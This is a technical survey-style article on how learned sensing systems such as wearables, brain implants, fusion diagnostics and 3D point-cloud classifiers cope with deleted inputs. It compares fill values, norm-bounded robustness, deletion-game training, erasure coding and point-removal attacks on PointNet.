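# How Learned Sensing Systems Cope When Inputs Are Deleted

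## What it means for an input to go missing

A learned sensing system uses a model, usually a neural network, to turn raw measurements into an estimate or a decision. The model's parameters come from training data rather than hand-written rules. Examples include the software that finds pedestrians in a car's laser scans and the program in a wristband that recognises which exercise the wearer is doing. Input deletion is the loss of some measurements before they reach the model. A broken part, a weak radio link or an attacker can cause it.

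Such losses are common. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of its 1.6 million day-long records from wearable devices was complete. The average record lacked 49% of its readings, even though the dataset excluded records with more than 80% missing. Yet developers often test their models only on complete data. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) criticizes fusion research for this, because nearly all published tests in the field assume that every instrument works.

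### Where measurements get lost

Data can be lost at any stage before it reaches the model. A sensor takes a reading, and driver software, which communicates with the hardware, passes it on in a standard format. Preprocessing then rescales and filters the readings and cuts them into pieces of fixed size, which the model uses to compute its output.

Most causes at the sensor are ordinary. A wristband switches a sensor off to save its battery, the wearer takes the device off, or a camera pixel dies. Gupta examined 300 runs of MAST, a British tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields), and found that two instruments had identical shares of missing data in every run. This was because they shared an electronic trigger, and when it fired late, both started late.

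Inputs can also go missing over a radio link. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* (Simeral, Hosman and colleagues, 2021) describes a brain implant whose cables were replaced with a transmitter. Every 50 microseconds, the transmitter sends one frame of data, which contains a reading from each of 96 electrodes. If the receiver cannot find the code that separates one frame from the next, all 96 readings are invalid. The system then substitutes the previous valid frame, so the decoder still gets a full set of plausible numbers.

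Sensor drivers differ in how they report a failed reading. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention for the robot software framework ROS, reserves three special values for distance sensors: minus infinity for an object too close to measure, plus infinity for a beam that found nothing in range, and NaN ("not a number") for an erroneous or missing measurement. Older drivers often wrote the maximum range plus one, which a later program with wider limits could treat as a real distance. Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects values below the minimum or above the maximum will let NaN through. A beam with no return suggests open space, so it is not quite a missing measurement.

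Preprocessing can delete data too. The wearable records in *LSM-2* lack some readings because software removed them as clearly spurious.

The unit that goes missing depends on the sensor. A sample is one reading at one moment. A point is one position in a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures on surfaces, and a pixel is one cell of an image. A channel is one stream of readings over time, such as the signal from a single electrode, and a whole sensor may have many channels. Real losses tend to come in blocks. For example, a wristband left on a bedside table loses all its channels until someone puts it back on. A percentage of missing data therefore doesn't show which units were lost or whether they were lost together.

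### Three outcomes of the same loss

Suppose a sensor records eight samples, the third and sixth go missing, and the average reading in the training data was 5. The model might then receive any of the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gap marked | 5 | 6 | ? | 9 | 7 | ? | 3 | 5 |
| Filled with zero | 5 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
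| Filled with the training mean | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Filled with the last reading | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Record closed up | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | – | – |

If two readings are missing and the gap is marked, the system loses only those readings. Replacing them with a fill value, a number that stands in for a missing measurement, keeps the record at its full length but adds two false readings. How far these are from the true values depends on the fill value chosen. Gupta compared fill values on a recurrent network (one that processes readings in time order) that forecasts the electric current in the plasma, and found that none was best in every case. When half of all values were set to zero at random, the network's error rose by 57%. Carrying the last valid reading forward instead removed almost all of that increase. But when the whole second half of the time window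 was missing, filling it with the training mean gave a larger error than filling it with zeros. Gupta trained each network only once, on 200 runs of the machine, so the exact figures could change if the training were repeated.

The closed-up record contains no false numbers, but every position from the third onward now holds the wrong reading. Information theory can measure the effect of such deletions on a message in which each bit goes missing independently with probability d. If the receiver sees a marker at each gap, the channel can carry 1 − d bits of information per transmitted bit. *An Overview of Capacity Results for Synchronization Channels* (2019) traces this result back more than 70 years. If the gaps close up, the exact capacity is unknown, but *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) narrows it to a small range. With one bit in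 ten lost, the capacity is about 0.57, compared with 0.9 when the gaps are marked. With half the bits lost, it is between 0.114 and 0.131, compared with 0.5. These figures apply to coded messages and not to sensor signals, but the extra loss has the same cause in both, which is that the receiver no longer knows which moment each surviving reading belongs to.

Brain implants have this problem. Dastin-van Rijn, Provenza and colleagues (2022), in *PELP*, worked with a device that sends its data in numbered packets and typically loses as much as 5% of them. A skipped number shows that a packet is missing, but not exactly how many samples it held, because packet sizes vary and the clocks are imprecise. Everything after the gap may therefore be assigned the wrong time. To correct this, they try each plausible gap length and keep the one that makes the timing of the implant's regular electrical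 pulses consistent across the gap.

Point clouds mostly escape the timing problem. A set has no order, so removing a point shifts nothing. The cloud just gets smaller.

### Masks, and whether the system knows

A compact notation covers the filled cases. Write the input as a vector x, and let m be a mask of the same length, with 1 where a measurement survives and 0 where it is gone. With c for the fill values, the model receives

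x̃ = m⊙x + (1−m)⊙c,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example m = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Zero fill sets c to zero and leaves x̃ = m⊙x, the form that Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, uses for detectors of earthquakes and machine faults, with one mask entry for each channel. For last-reading fill, c depends on x itself. Units matter here as well. Many pipelines rescale each channel so that its training mean becomes zero, and a zero inserted after that step is really a mean fill. The closed-up record falls outside the notation, since its entries no longer line up with those of x.

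A deletion is *detected* if the system identifies where it happened, so that it can mark the gap or fill it deliberately. It is *undetected* if the system does not identify the deletion and treats the fill value or the shortened record as real data. Both cases can produce the same x̃, but the system has m only when the deletion is detected. Xu and colleagues' network uses m to leave the missing stretches out of its computation and to put a learned placeholder where they were when it has to reconstruct the full record.

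Undetected deletion is harder to guard against because the false reading can look normal. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of a "stuck-at" fault, in which a channel reports one constant value whatever the true value is. The true signal is lost, but the data show no gap. A second recording can sometimes reveal the loss. *DBSsync*, a tool for aligning brain-implant data with other recordings, compares artifacts that should coincide in both and treats a mismatch of more than 200 milliseconds as a sign of lost data.

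### Random and chosen deletion

Deletion is random when which parts of the input go missing depends on neither the model nor the input's content. It is chosen when an adversary, or a tester running a worst-case search, removes the parts whose loss does the most harm. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) builds classifiers for chosen deletion because nobody can know in advance which features will fail, and a random model of failure may be wrong.

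Deleting a feature at random can do much less harm than deleting one chosen by an adversary. Suppose a linear classifier adds up one contribution from each feature and is correct when the sum is positive. If four features contribute 5, 1, 1 and −3, the sum is 4. Setting one contribution to zero at random leaves an average sum of 3, and the classifier stays correct in three of the four possible cases. An adversary would remove the 5, which lowers the sum to −1 and makes the answer wrong.

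For a linear classifier, the worst deletion of K features is easy to find because it removes the K largest contributions. Neural networks have no such shortcut. One of Globerson and Roweis's examples deletes 50 pixels from a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, and there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to pick 50 pixels out of 784. Attacking or testing a network at that scale requires a heuristic search, and failing to find a harmful deletion is only weak evidence that none exists.

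Some real faults are neither random nor adversarial. Gupta argues that heat and electromagnetic bursts can knock out a tokamak's sensors just before the plasma escapes confinement, when the forecast matters most. The loss then depends on what the sensors are measuring. Random deletion is a convenient test, but it can be easier to handle than faults like these. How common they are seems unsettled. The gaps Gupta measured on MAST were mostly at the start of a run, and an expert's feedback suggested that sensors on other machines more often fail after the escape has begun.

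### Added perturbations and the defences against them

Most work on the robustness of neural networks studies attacks that change measurements without removing any. The attacker adds a small vector δ to the input, so the model receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length. A *norm-bounded perturbation* is one whose norm stays under a fixed budget ε. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker may change all eight samples in the example at once, each by at most half a unit. In image recognition, the budget is usually small enough that a person would not notice the change. This is the standard threat model, or description of what an attacker may do. Deletion fits this model poorly, and for point clouds it sometimes does not fit at all. Naderi and Bajić (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses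 on 3D Point Cloud Classification* that these norms can compare two clouds only if both have the same number of points.

*Adversarial training* is the best-known defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer, L for the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), S for the set of allowed perturbations and E for the average over the data. The inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training example, and the outer step adjusts the model to perform well despite it. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.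 Any guarantee covers only the perturbations in S.

The inner step needs a search method, and the usual one is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each entry whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every entry a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

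xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

with Π for the pulling back. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which is decent evidence that PGD finds close to the worst case. They grant that rare, worse perturbations might escape it.

*Deletion training*, also called input dropout or sensor dropout, prepares a model for missing data more directly, by removing random parts of the input during training. Kurosawa sets each of eight channels to zero with probability 0.2, always keeping at least one, so a typical training example lacks one or two channels and about one in six is intact. Deletion training can also remove single samples. *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025) describes "time-dropout", which drops random samples from two kinds of brain signal at every training step,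 because the devices that record them can fail independently.

A *certificate* is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's output for one particular input. Unlike a passed test, it covers every allowed change, including those that no search would have found. It applies only to the stated kind of change, so a certificate against small added perturbations does not cover missing pixels unless the proof also covers deletions.

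This raises two questions. The first is how well learned sensing systems hold up when part of their input is missing, which may depend on the unit lost, what fills the gap, and whether someone chose its location. The second is whether defences against small added perturbations also protect against deletion. Kurosawa gives a reason to doubt that they do. Losing a sensor removes a channel of information, while noise corrupts the information inside a channel, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. However, a filled deletion changes the input by δ = (1−m)⊙(c − x), which is itself an added perturbation, though it may be far larger than the budget those defences are built for.

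## When a deletion fits inside a norm bound

The change δ = (1−m)⊙(c − x) is zero wherever a measurement survives, so its size depends only on the missing entries and the values that replaced them. If D is the set of missing positions and has k members, then

- ‖δ‖₀ is the number of positions in D where cᵢ differs from xᵢ, which is at most k;
- ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of (cᵢ − xᵢ)² over D;
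- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest |cᵢ − xᵢ| in D.

The ℓ0 size is the number of changed entries, regardless of how far each one moved. It is not strictly a norm, though researchers usually treat it as one. A guarantee against every perturbation up to size ε in one of these norms also covers any deletion whose δ is no larger than ε in the same norm.

### How the fill value changes the size

Take the record 5, 6, 8, 9, 7, 4, 3, 5 again, with its third and sixth samples missing. Each fill value gives a different δ:

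| Fill value | Change at sample 3 | Change at sample 6 | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8 | −4 | 2 | 8.9 | 8 |
| Training mean (5) | −3 | +1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Last reading | −2 | +3 | 2 | 3.6 | 3 |

The same two readings are missing in every row. If the first sample had been missing instead, mean fill would have restored the lost 5 exactly, and all three sizes would be zero.

Deleting a pixel can exceed a norm bound many times over, depending on the pixel's original value and the fill value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 of the full range, or eight grey levels. With black fill (0), a pixel of value 200 changes by 25 times the budget, while a pixel of value 5 changes by only five levels and stays within it. With a mid-grey fill of 128, the bright pixel changes by 72 levels (nine times the budget) and the dark one by 123 (more than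 fifteen times), so the dark pixel now changes more.

Deletions and ℓ∞ attacks are closer in size when measured in the ℓ2 norm. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and an ℓ∞ attack that moves all of them by eight levels has a Euclidean length of about 443 levels. Setting five values of 200 to zero gives about the same length, 447. Certificates tend to cover shorter distances than this. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites as the state of the art a method that correctly classifies 71% of a set of ImageNet photographs under any ℓ2 change of up to 127 levels. Setting a single value of 200 to zero exceeds that limit.

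Sensor channels do somewhat better if the pipeline rescales them. Suppose each channel is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the pipeline fills gaps with zeros. A lost reading then lies within 0.3 of its fill value about 24% of the time, and lost readings from three independent channels all do so about 1.3% of the time. An ℓ∞ guarantee of 0.3 would therefore cover some single losses by chance, but almost no losses of three or more channels.

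The size of δ also depends on how the system represents a gap. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, wanted a symbol for a missing pixel that a network would not mistake for black or any other colour. They write a grey value s, between 0 and 1, as the pair (s, 1−s), and a missing pixel as (0, 0). The entries of a real pixel add up to one, so deleting any pixel changes the pair by a total of exactly one, whatever its colour. At least one entry must then move by half the range or more, and half the range is about 16 times the 8/255 budget. Marking gaps this way therefore pushes every deletion outside the usual ℓ∞ bound, even though it makes the loss easier to handle. The norm of δ is thus a poor guide to how much harm a deletion does.

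### Two classifiers that ℓ∞ cannot tell apart

A linear example shows that the two kinds of robustness can be completely separate. Two classifiers each multiply five features by their own weights, sum the products, and add a bias of −5. Each classifies the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) correctly if the total is positive.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
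| Score on the full input | 5 | 5 |
| Worst score, ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst score, one feature set to 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Worst score, two features set to 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Worst score, three features set to 0 | −3 | −1 |

In the ℓ∞ row, the attacker can move every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 10 for both classifiers, so both lose 3 at a budget of 0.3, and both fail only when the budget reaches 0.5. Deleting a feature and filling it with zero removes its whole contribution to the score, and the first classifier has one contribution of 6. Two classifiers that are equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks can therefore differ in their robustness to deletion.

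Robustness to deletion doesn't guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes either. If the second classifier has a sixth feature with weight 10 and a value of 0 in this input, deleting that feature changes nothing, because it already equals the fill value. But an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 can now lower the score by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to −1.

The ℓ2 norm distinguishes the original two classifiers. A change of ℓ2 size ε lowers the score by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, so the first classifier is safe up to 5/√40 ≈ 0.79 and the second up to 5/√20 ≈ 1.12. Zeroing one feature here is a change of size 1, which is within the second classifier's safe distance but not the first's. The ℓ2 guarantee alone therefore rules out harm to the second classifier from any single deletion. Fitting inside a norm bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since zeroing two features has size 1.41, which is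 outside the guarantee, and the second classifier still answers correctly with a score of 1.

### The feature-deletion game

Globerson and Roweis built deletion into the training problem directly. They treat learning as a game in which one player picks the weights w and the other then deletes K features from each training example, setting them to zero. Their loss is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and grows in a straight line otherwise. With y = +1 or −1 for the correct answer and [·]₊ for "this number, or zero if it is negative", the worst-case loss on one example is

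[1 − y w·x + s]₊, where s is the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼ xⱼ.

The corresponding loss for an ℓ∞ attack has the same form, with ε‖w‖₁ in place of s, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ term depends only on the total weight and is the same for every input, while s depends on which features provide the evidence in a given input. With the bias included in the score, both classifiers in the table have zero loss on the full input and under the ℓ∞ attack. With one deletion, the first has a loss of [1 − 5 + 6]₊ = 2 and the second still has none, so only the deletion game penalises the first classifier during training.

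The full training problem adds the usual penalty on large weights:

min over w of ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ]₊,

where C sets the balance between the penalty and the loss. Each sᵢ hides a choice among all possible sets of K features, which looks unmanageable. Globerson and Roweis get round this by rewriting s as a minimum:

s = min of K z + Σⱼ vⱼ, with every vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼ xⱼ.

Here z is a threshold and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it. For the first classifier with K = 2, setting z = 1 gives 2 × 1 + 5 = 7, where 5 is the total excess and 7 is the sum of the two largest contributions. With s in this form, both parts of the problem are minimisations, so a standard quadratic programming solver can find the best weights exactly. The problem can become large, however, because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number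 of features.

Their tests compared this method with an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), which uses the same hinge loss and weight penalty but without the deletions. In a synthetic task with one dominant feature, the SVM's error rose as that feature went missing more often, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly flat. Random pixel deletion also hurt the robust classifier less than the SVM on pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with only 50 training images per digit. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best setting was K = 25, which makes sense because 25 pixels picked by an adversary can do as much damage as a larger number picked at random. The comparison slightly favored the robust classifier, because they chose K on held-out images with the same amount of deletion as the test images, and a real system seldom knows that amount beforehand.

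The game is unlike broken hardware in that the adversary may delete different features from each example, whereas a dead camera pixel is dead in every picture. Globerson and Roweis also considered a less pessimistic version in which the same K features are deleted from all examples, but they found no more efficient way to solve it than trying every set of K features. That is impractical for images but feasible for a machine with eight sensor channels, where there are only 28 ways to lose two.

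### Later versions of the game

The first extension came from the same group. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis gave a faster solver in *Dataset Shift* (2008, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues) and used it to train a spam filter with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others. Accuracy rose from 77.20% for the SVM to 86.63% with K = 14, although nobody had deleted any words from the test emails. The gain presumably came from relying less on words peculiar to the first inbox. Globerson and colleagues also concede that planning for a worst-case adversary may lower accuracy when training data is plentiful or no deletions are expected, and that K = 0 is then the better choice.

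Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, changed this setup in two ways. They gave each feature a value that reflects its importance and let the adversary delete any set whose total value stays under a limit. They also capped the largest single weight instead of penalising the squared length of the weight vector, so the classifier has to spread its weight. In the five-feature example, a cap of 2 with a total weight of 10 leaves only the second classifier. They tested the method on 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipping each label with probability 0.2 and then adding two extra features that copied the label. With one copy removed, both their method and an SVM made no errors. With both removed, the SVM's error was 0.477, close to chance, and theirs was 0.22. They had assigned the two copies high values, which gave their method information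 the SVM lacked. Still, the 20 ordinary features were enough for a good classifier, and the SVM had made little use of them.

Training a linear model against small ℓ∞ changes could make deletion more harmful. The ε‖w‖₁ term in the ℓ∞ loss penalises the sum of absolute weights, and such penalties tend to produce sparse classifiers, which rely on few features. In arguing for spreading weight across features, Dekel and Shamir point out that sparsity makes a classifier more fragile when features go missing. Neural networks may behave differently, and only measurements on sensor data can show whether they do.

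*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes deletion training as a game in which an adversary multiplies each feature by independent random noise. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, the most damaging noise is random deletion, which sets each feature to zero with probability p and scales the remaining features up by 1/(1−p) to keep the average the same. Training with such deletions is therefore the best response in this game. In the two-classifier example, this noise leaves the average score unchanged and adds a variance of p/(1−p) times the sum of the squared contributions. That sum is 40 for the first classifier and 20 for the second, so random deletion distinguishes the two, which an ℓ∞ attack could not. The adversary controls only the distribution of the noise. It cannot look at one input and remove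 the feature that matters most, as the adversary in Globerson and Roweis's game can, so the guarantee concerns average loss and doesn't extend to chosen deletions.

All these games fill the gap with zero, whereas Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study chosen deletion with the gaps marked. In their example, a college applicant takes two admission tests and reports only the better score. The college cannot distinguish this applicant from someone who took one test, so it cannot accept the one-test applicant without also accepting the one who withheld a score. They can compute the best possible rule under this constraint if the distribution of applicants is known. They also note that withholding is a problem only when some data are missing for innocent reasons, since otherwise the college could reject every incomplete application. Likewise,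 a sensing system whose channels never failed on their own could treat any gap as an alarm, but gaps are routine on a wristband, so this rule would trigger constant false alarms there.

### Replacements, errors and erasures

If deletions are large changes in few places, the ℓ0 size seems the natural way to bound them. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) explicitly pairs feature deletion with the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two vectors differ. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) defines an ℓ0 attacker as one that may change a limited number of entries by any amount. Such an attacker could choose any fill value, so a model that withstands k arbitrary replacements also withstands k deletions with any fill, as long as the record keeps its length. Levine and Feizi's certificates, which come from classifying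 many copies of an image with most pixels randomly dropped, give this stronger guarantee against arbitrary replacements.

But this protection is stronger than deletion requires. Suppose the features in the linear example can range from −1 to 1. Replacing a 1 with −1 lowers the second classifier's score by 4 points, twice as much as replacing it with 0, so the classifier withstands two deletions but only one such replacement. If the replacement can be any number, changing a single feature can defeat every linear classifier that gives that feature any weight. Much of this extra harm comes from the attacker's choice of values. Dekel and Shamir also analyse replacing features with random noise that has an average of zero and a limited range. The errors then partly cancel, and their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of replaced features.

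Coding theory quantifies the difference exactly. A code is a set of allowed messages, or codewords, and its minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two of them differ. An erasure is a symbol missing at a known position, and an error is a symbol changed at an unknown position. A code with minimum distance d can correct any d − 1 erasures but only ⌊(d−1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down (Mazumdar, 2017, *Coding Theory and Applications*). Since two codewords differ in at least d positions, at least one of those positions survives d − 1 erasures and shows which codeword was sent. Errors are harder to correct because they can supply evidence for the wrong codeword. If just over half of the differing positions change to match the other codeword, the message becomes closer to that codeword than to the one sent.

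The simplest case repeats one bit three times, so the codewords are 000 and 111 and d = 3. If two symbols of 111 are deleted and the gaps are marked (detected deletion), the receiver gets 1?? and can recover the codeword. If the gaps become zeros without being marked (undetected deletion), it gets 100, and a majority vote gives the wrong answer. A receiver designed for faults that only produce zeros can still decode 100 correctly, because no such fault could have put a 1 into 000. Knowing the fill value can therefore make up for part of the missing mask, but a defence against arbitrary replacements doesn't use that information.

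The factor of two also holds for random losses. Mazumdar shows that if a code works when each bit flips with probability p, it works at least as well when each bit is erased with probability 2p. The receiver could replace each erased bit with a coin toss, which would be right half the time, so each bit would be wrong with probability p.

Overlapping sensors provide redundancy similar to that of a code, and the result suggests that detecting failures can roughly double the number a system can tolerate. Unlike codewords, however, readings from two different scenes are not guaranteed to differ in some minimum number of places, and a trained network may fall well short of that doubling.

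### When the input changes length

These norms don't apply to a closed-up record because its entries no longer line up with the original's. Adding two zeros to the end of 5, 6, 9, 7, 3, 5 makes the subtraction possible, but then six of the eight positions differ from the original, although only two samples were lost. Huang and colleagues likewise object that a norm-based neighbourhood of a sequence leaves out even slightly misaligned copies of it.

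Huang and colleagues instead use *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The closed-up record is at edit distance 2 from the original, which matches what happened to it. Their method and a later one, *AdaptDel* (2025), certify classifiers in this distance by randomly deleting parts of the input. Huang and colleagues work with sequences from a finite alphabet, such as the bytes of a computer program. This matters for sensors because edit distance counts replacing 8 with 8.01 the same as replacing it with 100. Two recordings of the same vibration, each with a little noise, could differ at every sample and so be as far apart as two unrelated signals. A practical version for sensor data would need to tolerate small differences as well as count edits.

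Point clouds need a different distance measure because their points have no order. Set distances match each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps, and the Chamfer distance combines their averages in both directions. After a deletion, every surviving point still has an exact match in the original, so only the removed points contribute. For example, if a cloud has five points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the point at 1 gives a Hausdorff distance of 1. Removing the point at 10 instead gives 7, because the nearest remaining point is at 3.

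The Hausdorff distance captures something that a count of points misses, but it can be small even when many points are lost. Removing every second point from a densely scanned surface halves the data and barely changes the distance. A model that depends on how many points fall on an object could fail even though the distance looks negligible. For point clouds, it seems safer to report both the distance and the number of points deleted.

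### When the remaining data fit two answers

No choice of distance or training method lets a model distinguish inputs that differ only at deleted positions. Suppose two complete inputs, x and x′, have different correct answers but agree at every position that survives, so that m⊙x = m⊙x′. With the same fill values, the model receives the same x̃ in both cases, so it must give the same answer to both and be wrong on at least one. Adding randomness doesn't help, since the model can only divide its guesses between the two. Similarly, a decoder for a code with minimum distance d can't tell two codewords apart when d erasures land on exactly the positions where they differ. Globerson and Roweis cap the number of deletions because an adversary who could remove everything would leave nothing to learn from.

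Real data usually make one answer more likely than another, so the limit is a minimum error rate rather than a complete loss. If the surviving measurements give the most likely answer a probability q, no model can be right more than a fraction q of the time on such inputs. In Dekel and Shamir's test with both label copies gone, the flipped labels made the minimum error about 0.2. Their model's error of 0.22 was therefore nearly the best possible, and more training could not have brought it close to zero. An error rate under deletion is hard to interpret without knowing this minimum.

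When the surviving data fit two answers about equally well, the system should abstain or report both. Huang and colleagues' classifier votes on many randomly shortened copies of the input and abstains if the votes don't clear a threshold with enough statistical confidence. But a split vote is only a rough sign that the data are ambiguous, since a poor model can give different answers for copies of a clear input, or the same answer for copies of an ambiguous one.

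Abstaining also depends on detecting the loss. When Globerson and Roweis let their adversary delete 50 pixels from an image of an eight, it removed the strokes that distinguish an eight from a five. Deleted pixels are filled with zero, the same value as the background, so the erased ink looks like blank paper. A system with the mask can infer that the missing pixels might have held those strokes and abstain because both digits are possible, whereas a system without it has only what looks like an ordinary five.

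## Removing points from 3D object scans

Point clouds are a good first case because removing a point leaves no gap to fill and nothing in the input to mark the loss. Most experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories such as chairs and lamps. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each object's surface, scale the cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius one, and train a network to name the category.

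### How PointNet combines the points

*PointNet* (2016) introduced the network on which much of this research builds. PointNet passes each point separately through the same small network h, which turns its three coordinates into K numbers called features. For each feature, it keeps only the largest value that any point produced. A second network γ then turns the K maxima into a category:

f(S) = γ( max over x in S of h(x) ).

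The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the points, which matters because a point cloud has no order. An average doesn't depend on order either, but it gave 83.8% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 87.1% for the maximum.

A small example has five points and three features:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 |
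| E | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Points A, C and D supply the three maxima, so they form the *critical subset*. As long as they remain, removing B and E cannot change the output. The critical subset has at most K points, because each feature needs only one point for its maximum. In the standard network K is 1,024, as large as the usual cloud, so this limit alone does not guarantee that any point can be removed without changing the output. In practice the subset is much smaller. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) counted about 450 to 500 critical points in clouds of 2,048.

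### Why random loss does little harm

When half of the points went missing at random, PointNet lost only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy. *PointNet* compares this with VoxNet, an older network that divides space into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid and records which cells contain points. VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0% with half the points gone. PointNet doesn't use a grid, but in VoxNet's grid a cell that loses all its points looks the same as empty space, so the grid in effect fills the gap with zeros.

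The critical subset explains only part of this robustness, because losing half the points at random also removes about half of the critical ones. The rest comes from other points that can substitute for the missing ones. In the example, removing A lowers the first maximum only from 9 to 8, because B is nearly as high. Removing C causes a larger drop, from 7 to 3 in the second maximum. When *Learning to Sample* (2018) removed the entire critical subset from every cloud, PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, so most critical points evidently had a good substitute nearby.

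Points that can substitute for one another protect a feature far better against random loss than against deliberate removal. Suppose ten neighbouring points on the base of a lamp all give a similar high value for one feature. If 200 of the scan's 1,024 points are lost at random, the chance of losing all ten is less than one in ten million. An attacker who can remove 200 points can erase that feature by removing just those ten.

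Taking a maximum isn't always more robust. *A Closer Look at Local Aggregation Operators in Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) compared five ways of combining neighbouring points in networks that label the parts of an object. The maximum performed clearly worse than the other four when points were missing. This may be because those networks take maxima over small neighbourhoods, which contain fewer substitutes for a missing point than a whole cloud does.

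### Finding the most harmful points

To attack a network by deleting points, an attacker has to know which points matter most. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines a point's contribution as the loss without it minus the loss with it. Trying every set of 200 points is impossible, and a gradient can't directly measure the effect of deleting a point because a point is either present or absent.

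They therefore approximate deletion by moving the point to the centre of the cloud. The centre carries little information, since the points of a real object lie on its surface and every cloud has its centre in the same place. To test the approximation, they compared deleting 100 points with moving the same 100 to the centre in thousands of clouds. PointNet gave both versions the same category more than 95% of the time.

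Sliding is continuous, so it has a gradient. Let rᵢ be the distance of point i from the centre and L the loss. Moving the point all the way in changes the loss by roughly −rᵢ · ∂L/∂rᵢ. Zheng and colleagues score each point with a slightly more general formula:

sᵢ = −rᵢ^(1+α) · ∂L/∂rᵢ.

With α set to 1, the method gives extra weight to points far from the centre. It needs only one backward pass through the network to score every point.

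These scores treat each point separately, but a point may become important only after its neighbour is removed. The attack therefore removes the five points with the highest scores, scores the remaining points again, and repeats this for 40 rounds, removing 200 points in total.

The tests also covered two successors of PointNet. PointNet++ applies PointNet to small regions and then to larger ones, while DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the links. The second dataset, 3D-MNIST, consists of handwritten digits turned into point clouds. The table gives accuracy with 200 of 1,024 points removed, except that for the two successors, the random columns give the range over all tests with up to 200 points removed.

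| Network | ModelNet40, random | ModelNet40, chosen | 3D-MNIST, random | 3D-MNIST, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 44.3% | 94.8% | 49.2% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 95–96% | 59.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 96–97% | 76.4% |

Removing the same number of points can therefore barely affect PointNet's accuracy or cut it by about half, depending on which points are removed. With 600 points gone, accuracy stayed above 80% when they were removed at random but fell almost to zero when they were chosen deliberately.

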